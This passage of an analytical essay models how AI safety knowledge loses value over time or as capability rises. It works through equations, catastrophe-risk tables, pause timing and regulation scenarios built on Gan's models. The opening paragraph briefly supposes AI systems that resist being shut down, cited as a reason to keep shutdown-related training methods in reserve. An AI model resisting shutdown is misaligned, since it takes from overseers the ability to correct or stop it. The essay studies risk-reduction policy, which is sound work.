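Safety knowledge can also gain value as AI improves. Iterated amplification is largely unused because asking people to break down every task costs too much. If AI systems could do most of that work reliably, this old idea might provide protection for the first time. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. One example is training AI systems not to resist being shut down, which would become more valuable if current methods began to produce systems that resist.

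*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) suggests how older safety knowledge might gain value. It tested whether AI systems could research ten known ways in which models fail to behave as intended. The systems needed failures that people had already described and knew how to measure, so their success probably made that earlier work more valuable.

The gain has limits. The study covered only problems that researchers could measure with public benchmarks or automated tools, and did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The benchmarks also need adjusting for each model as the tasks become easier. The same advance in AI can therefore make a description of a safety problem more useful but the test for it less informative.

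Better AI may also make new safety research more productive, which Gan includes in some versions of the model. This would not make existing knowledge more valuable. If an AI system helps researchers produce twice as much protection next year, S grows faster, but the protection they built up last year stays the same.

Some safety methods may work only while AI systems are within a certain range of capability. Automated research, for example, needs systems that are capable enough to help but not so capable that people can't check the results. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. Such a method would then protect people for half as long, even if nobody forgot anything about it.

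## What the decay rate changes in a model of AI catastrophe

In Gan's scenario, AI capability rises steeply over 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe increases from 75 percent to about 80 percent if safety knowledge loses 15 percent of its value a year. Over decades, the choice of decay rate can change the remaining hazard by a large factor. The effect also depends on whether knowledge loses value as time passes or as capability rises, and on how research spending turns into protection.

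### Models with and without a lasting stock

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models spending that directly lowers the probability of catastrophe. The spending builds no stock for later periods, so the model has no depreciation rate. This assumption suits spending such as paying people to monitor AI systems, where the protection ends when the spending does.

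In Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), at the other extreme, safety technology never loses value, so a safety idea helps for ever. As Gan summarises the model, society divides its scientists between technology for consumption and a stock of safety technology. The hazard rises with consumption and falls with the output of safety goods, and safety technology raises productivity in making those goods.

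Gan's papers from 2026 share one model of safety knowledge. The two already described concern limits on risk and the allocation of computing power. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the model to rival countries that agree to pause, and Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies it to competing laboratories. In all four, the basic equation has no decay term:

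dS/dt = σ × y(s)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and σ = 0.0861 is the amount a month of research adds to it at the usual effort. The multiplier y(s) is 1 when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of computing power. It rises to only about 2.7 when safety research gets all the computing power, because returns diminish within each month.

### Losing knowledge as capability rises

Two of the papers include a variant with transfer loss:

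dS/dt = research output − d × (dF/dt) × S

The capability index F runs from 0 to 1 over the scenario, and the decay rate d sets how quickly knowledge loses value as F rises. When F rises by ΔF, existing knowledge keeps the fraction e^(−d × ΔF) of its value. Gan sets d to ln 2, so an initial stock keeps half its value when F rises from 0 to 1, and about 71 percent when F rises from 0 to 0.5.

With this loss, the risk at full speed rises from 75 to 87.4 percent in Gan's calculation. Full speed means the laboratory keeps its usual division of computing power and nobody regulates it. The danger that AI systems would pose without any safety knowledge is the same in both cases.

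These percentages rest on judgements and assumptions and are not forecasts based on data. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed much of the rest, including the share of the danger that comes late. Gan chose the value of d to represent a loss of half rather than estimating it from the record of any safety method.

Transfer loss affects when a pause is most useful. A laboratory that pauses early builds knowledge that must stay useful through almost the whole rise in capability. If it waits, its new knowledge must stay useful through less of that rise, but the laboratory lacks the extra protection in the meantime. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the computing power normally used for capability research goes to safety research, rescaling the hazard so that the risk without a pause is always 75 percent.

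| Productivity of safety research over the scenario | Knowledge surviving the full rise | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 14.8 percent | 14.8 percent |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15.2 percent | 15.2 percent |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 30.6 percent | 30.6 percent |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30.2 percent | 27.1 percent |

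If half the knowledge is lost, the best time to start the pause moves from month 0 to month 2.1, but waiting until then lowers the risk by just 0.03 percentage points. The loss itself matters much more, because it roughly doubles the risk that remains after the pause. Waiting helps noticeably only if research also becomes more productive as AI improves.

The best start date also depends on the length of the scenario. When Gan extends it to 36 months, with half the knowledge lost and constant productivity, the best start moves to month 21.3, but the delay gains only about 1.1 percentage points.

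Transfer loss changes whether some regulations help at all. Gan sets several rules so that each delays development by at most 12 months. Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research lower the risk by 58.6 percentage points if all knowledge survives, and by 47.2 if half does. A cap on the monthly hazard lowers the risk by 10.5 points in the first case but raises it by 1.9 in the second. The cap does badly because it slows development late, when existing systems are already dangerous and a laboratory may spend many extra months with them.

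The best fixed division of computing power changes much less. Gan looks for one that does reasonably well under 13 assumptions about safety research, within a limit on what customers lose. If half the knowledge turns out to be lost, the chosen division leaves at most 0.12 percentage points more risk than the best one in the same comparison. A regulator could choose such a division without knowing d, although it would not know how much danger remained.

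### Adding calendar decay to the same scenario

Gan's papers do not include a case in which safety knowledge decays with time alone, so the calendar-decay figures below are new calculations using Gan's equations and inputs.

If the stock loses a share δ each year, the equivalent continuous monthly rate is κ = −ln(1 − δ)/12. At 15 percent a year, κ is 0.0135. With the usual research effort, the stock follows:

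dS/dt = 0.0861 − κS

S(t) = (0.0861/κ) × (1 − e^(−κt))

The next step is to find the knowledge missing at each level of capability. Let t(F) be the month in which capability reaches F at full speed. Without decay the stock would then be 0.0861 × t(F), so the shortfall is:

L(F) = 0.0861 × t(F) − S(t(F))

A shortfall of L multiplies the hazard by e^L. In Gan's scenario, the hazard per unit of capability at full speed is 0.381 × 9^F, which puts three-quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability range. The cumulative hazard H and the risk P are then:

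H = 0.381 × ∫ 9^F × e^(L(F)) dF, for F from 0 to 1

P = 1 − e^(−H)

With no decay, L is zero throughout, H is 1.386 and P is 75 percent, as expected. The unprotected danger is fixed in the table, as it is in Gan's 87.4 percent figure.

| Loss of knowledge | Stock S at month 18 | Hazard of the final system, compared with no loss | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.00 times | 75 percent |
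| 5 percent a year | 1.49 | 1.06 times | 77 percent |
| 15 percent a year | 1.38 | 1.19 times | 80 percent |
| 30 percent a year | 1.20 | 1.42 times | 84 percent |
| 52 percent a year | 0.94 | 1.84 times | 90 percent |
| Half over the full rise in capability | 0.94 | 1.84 times | 87 percent |

Ordinary depreciation rates have a modest effect because the knowledge is new. At month 18 the average piece of safety knowledge is nine months old, so depreciation of 15 percent a year has removed about 11 percent of the stock. Even at 73.3 percent a year, the implausible rate that Li and Hall estimated for car research, the risk would be about 94 percent.

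For an 18-month scenario, a better estimate of how much a month of safety research achieves would help a modeller more than knowing whether the stock of knowledge decays at 5 or 15 percent. In Gan's calculations, halving the productivity of safety research raises the risk of catastrophe to 93.5 percent, and increasing it by half lowers the risk to 51.1 percent.

The conclusion is similar if one starts with a lower risk. In this scenario, decay of 15 percent a year raises the cumulative hazard by about 15 percent, whatever its initial level. The two percentages are close only by coincidence. A risk of 25 percent without decay would become about 28 percent with it.

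### What the original judgement already includes

It may be wrong to move from 75 to 80 percent at all. Gan calculated the unprotected danger from the 75 percent judgement by assuming that knowledge does not decay. If the people who made that judgement already expected some safety methods to become outdated, adding decay would count it twice.

One could instead keep the risk at full speed at 75 percent and recalculate the unprotected danger for each decay rate. Decay would still make early research less useful. Gan set the productivity of safety research using a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace and computing power stops growing. This pause lowers the risk to 40 percent without decay, 43 percent with decay of 5 percent a year, 48 percent at 15 percent and 56 percent at 30 percent. The pause helps less when decay is faster because more of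 what researchers learn during it has lost its value by the dangerous final months.

The 40 percent is also a judgement by the AI Futures Project, though Gan chose to apply it to this pause. A modeller who accepts both judgements and a decay rate of 15 percent must assume that safety research is about a third more productive, adding roughly 0.115 a month. The extra productivity would offset the decay in this case but not over other periods, so the choice of decay rate still matters even when the model fits both judgements.

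### Converting transfer loss into an annual rate

A calendar rate of about 52 percent a year would leave the same final stock of knowledge as Gan's transfer loss. Losing half the knowledge over 18 months works out to 37 percent a year, but applying that as a calendar rate would leave more knowledge at the end.

This happens because capability reaches the middle of its range only at about month 15 and covers the other half in the last three months. Most of the safety knowledge already exists by month 15, and it loses at least 29 percent of its value as capability covers the second half of the range. Calendar decay of 37 percent a year would remove only about 11 percent over the same three months.

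A calendar decay rate of 52 percent a year gives the same final stock of knowledge as transfer loss, but it leaves too little knowledge earlier in the scenario, so the risk is 90 percent instead of 87 percent. A rate of about 42 percent gives the same risk as transfer loss but a larger final stock. The best annual rate therefore depends on which result the modeller wants to reproduce, and both rates would change if capability followed a different path.

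### Steady research over decades

If capability stays fixed and safety research continues at its usual pace, S keeps growing when there is no decay, but with calendar decay it levels off at 0.0861/κ, where the yearly loss equals the yearly gain.

| Time | S with no decay | S at 5 percent a year | S at 15 percent a year | S at 30 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.55 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.20 |
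| 5 years | 5.17 | 4.56 | 3.54 | 2.41 |
| 10 years | 10.33 | 8.08 | 5.11 | 2.82 |
| 20 years | 20.67 | 12.92 | 6.11 | 2.89 |
| Eventual level | No limit | 20.15 | 6.36 | 2.90 |

At a decay rate of 30 percent rather than 15 percent, the hazard is about 1.2 times as high after 18 months, ten times as high after ten years, and eventually 32 times as high. Safety knowledge eventually reduces the hazard from its unprotected level by a factor of almost 580 at the lower rate and 18 at the higher one.

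In the column without decay, twenty years of research at the usual pace divides the hazard by nearly a billion. That is implausible, so Gan's basic equation should not be extended this far. Over such a period, either knowledge loses value or later research achieves less than earlier research, and probably both.

Some proposals cover periods long enough for decay to matter. Gan discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Five years of safety research at the usual pace would divide the hazard by about 175 without decay, 34 with decay of 15 percent a year, and 11 with decay of 30 percent. Decay would also reduce the benefit of a slowdown. Gan calculates that the scenario would last 18 months if three laboratories raced and 69 months if they followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. Over 69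 months, decay of 15 percent a year would leave S at 3.9 instead of 5.9, making the final system about eight times as dangerous as it would be without decay.

A high enough decay rate can make a safety target unreachable. Gan's risk ceiling requires a stock of safety knowledge, S, of 4.05. At the usual pace of research, S reaches that level in 47 months without decay and in 75 months with decay of 15 percent a year. If decay exceeds about 22.5 percent a year, S levels off below 4.05.

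If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, the minimum time would fall to 17 months without decay, 20 months at a decay rate of 15 percent and 24 months at 30 percent. The laboratory would have 30 months in total before Gan's deadline, but it would also have to develop the system in that time.

Gan uses the same comparison to find how productive safety research must be before a regulator could promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Without decay, no policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 57 percent of the value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgements. Calendar decay of 15 percent a year raises that minimum to 70 percent, and decay of 30 percent a year raises it to 87 percent. These minimums assume that safety research gets every chip for the whole period, and they would be higher if it got fewer.

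### When to do the research

Calendar decay weakens the case for early research but does not easily overturn it. Gan derives a condition for how a laboratory should shift computing power between safety research and customers while it can freely adjust both. Without decay, the ratio of safety to customer computing should fall by at least 10.5 percent a month, partly because computing power becomes more valuable to customers as the total grows and AI improves.

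With calendar decay, the growth rate of this ratio becomes:

2κ − 2 × (hazard now / discounted hazard still ahead) − G + 2r − μ × dF/dt

G is the monthly growth rate of computing power, r is the discount rate, and μ measures how much the service to customers improves with capability. The condition discounts the future hazard at κ because today's knowledge will protect less against later dangers. It differs in form from Gan's condition only in this discounting and in the term 2κ, which favours waiting.

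The ratio should still fall by at least 8 percent a month if the decay rate is 15 percent a year, and by at least 5 percent a month if it is 30 percent. The ratio could start to rise only if the decay rate were above about 48 percent a year. These results depend on Gan's assumptions that computing power doubles every six months, that the danger ends when the scenario does, and that customers' services count equally at every date apart from ordinary discounting. Under those assumptions, a laboratory that used a decay rate from business research would usually still do more of its safety work early.

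Transfer loss has a similar effect. In Gan's cases without side effects on capability, losing half the knowledge cannot reverse the decline by itself, but it can if, as AI improves, safety research also becomes three times as productive.

### A year without safety research

Calendar decay and transfer loss differ most clearly in a year when capability stays constant and nobody does safety research. If the stock S starts at 4.05, calendar decay of 15 percent raises the hazard to 1.84 times its starting level by the end of the year, and decay of 30 percent raises it to 3.4 times. Transfer loss leaves both the stock and the hazard unchanged.

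In Gan's scenario, a year with no learning is unlikely, because half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power. Researchers might learn by studying systems already in use. A laboratory that used all its computing power to serve customers would still add 0.043 to S each month. With this learning, the hazard after a year would be only 1.14 times as high at 15 percent decay, but 2.2 times as high at 30 percent.

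At 15 percent decay, keeping S at 4.05 would require 0.055 units of new knowledge a month, or 64 percent of the usual research output. At 30 percent decay, it would require 140 percent of that output. This work would prevent a loss without producing visible improvement, like breeding wheat to resist new rust. If all the loss were transfer loss, a pause would need no such maintenance.

Rapid progress makes transfer loss larger than calendar decay. In the last three months of Gan's scenario, transfer loss removes 29 percent of the knowledge that existed at the start of those months, while calendar decay of 15 percent a year would remove about 4 percent. A modeller who represents transfer loss with an annual rate would therefore overstate the harm of pauses and the safety of rapid development.

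### How research turns into protection

The meaning of a decay rate depends on which stock it applies to. Let K be accumulated research effort, measured like an economist's research capital, and S the protection it provides. One possibility is that they are proportional:

S = a × K, so hazard = base hazard × e^(−aK)

Each additional unit of research then divides the hazard by the same factor. If K loses 15 percent of its value, so does S. Gan's equation works this way when research is measured in months of constant effort, since each month adds the same amount to S.

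Another possibility is that protection depends on the logarithm of research:

S = b × log K, so hazard = base hazard × K^(−b)

Here each doubling of K reduces the hazard by the same factor, so each further reduction by that factor takes more research than the last. A 15 percent loss of K subtracts about 0.16 × b from S, however large S is. Aschenbrenner's model belongs to this family because its hazard falls with a fixed power of safety output.

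| Protection at the start | Increase in hazard if S is proportional to K | Increase in hazard if S = log K |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard divided by 2 | 11 percent | 18 percent |
| Hazard divided by 57 | 84 percent | 18 percent |

Both columns describe the same 15 percent loss of research capital. This loss raises the risk more under the logarithmic form when the stock is small, but far more under the proportional form when the stock is large.

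The difference is even greater over long periods. With steady research, raising the decay rate from 15 to 30 percent eventually makes the hazard 32 times as high under the proportional form. Under the logarithmic form, the hazard becomes about 2.2 times as high if b is 1 and about 11 times as high if b is 3.

With the logarithmic form, if research spending grows steadily, changing δ only shifts log K, and therefore S, by a constant. Economists could keep using 15 percent because of the same algebra. Fitting the base hazard to today's estimated risk would absorb that constant, so the decay rate would have no further effect on the forecast while spending kept growing at the same pace. The decay rate would matter again if spending stopped or changed sharply.

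Nobody has measured S, so no data can show which form is better. The proportional form is hard to believe over long periods, because it implies that every year of research at Gan's usual pace divides the hazard by another 2.8. The logarithmic form allows for later methods that protect against the same failures as earlier ones, as several current techniques may do. But it can understate the loss if one change in AI systems makes most of those overlapping methods fail together. Protection would then fall by much more than 0.16 × b, and the error would come from treating the loss as a small percentage of K.
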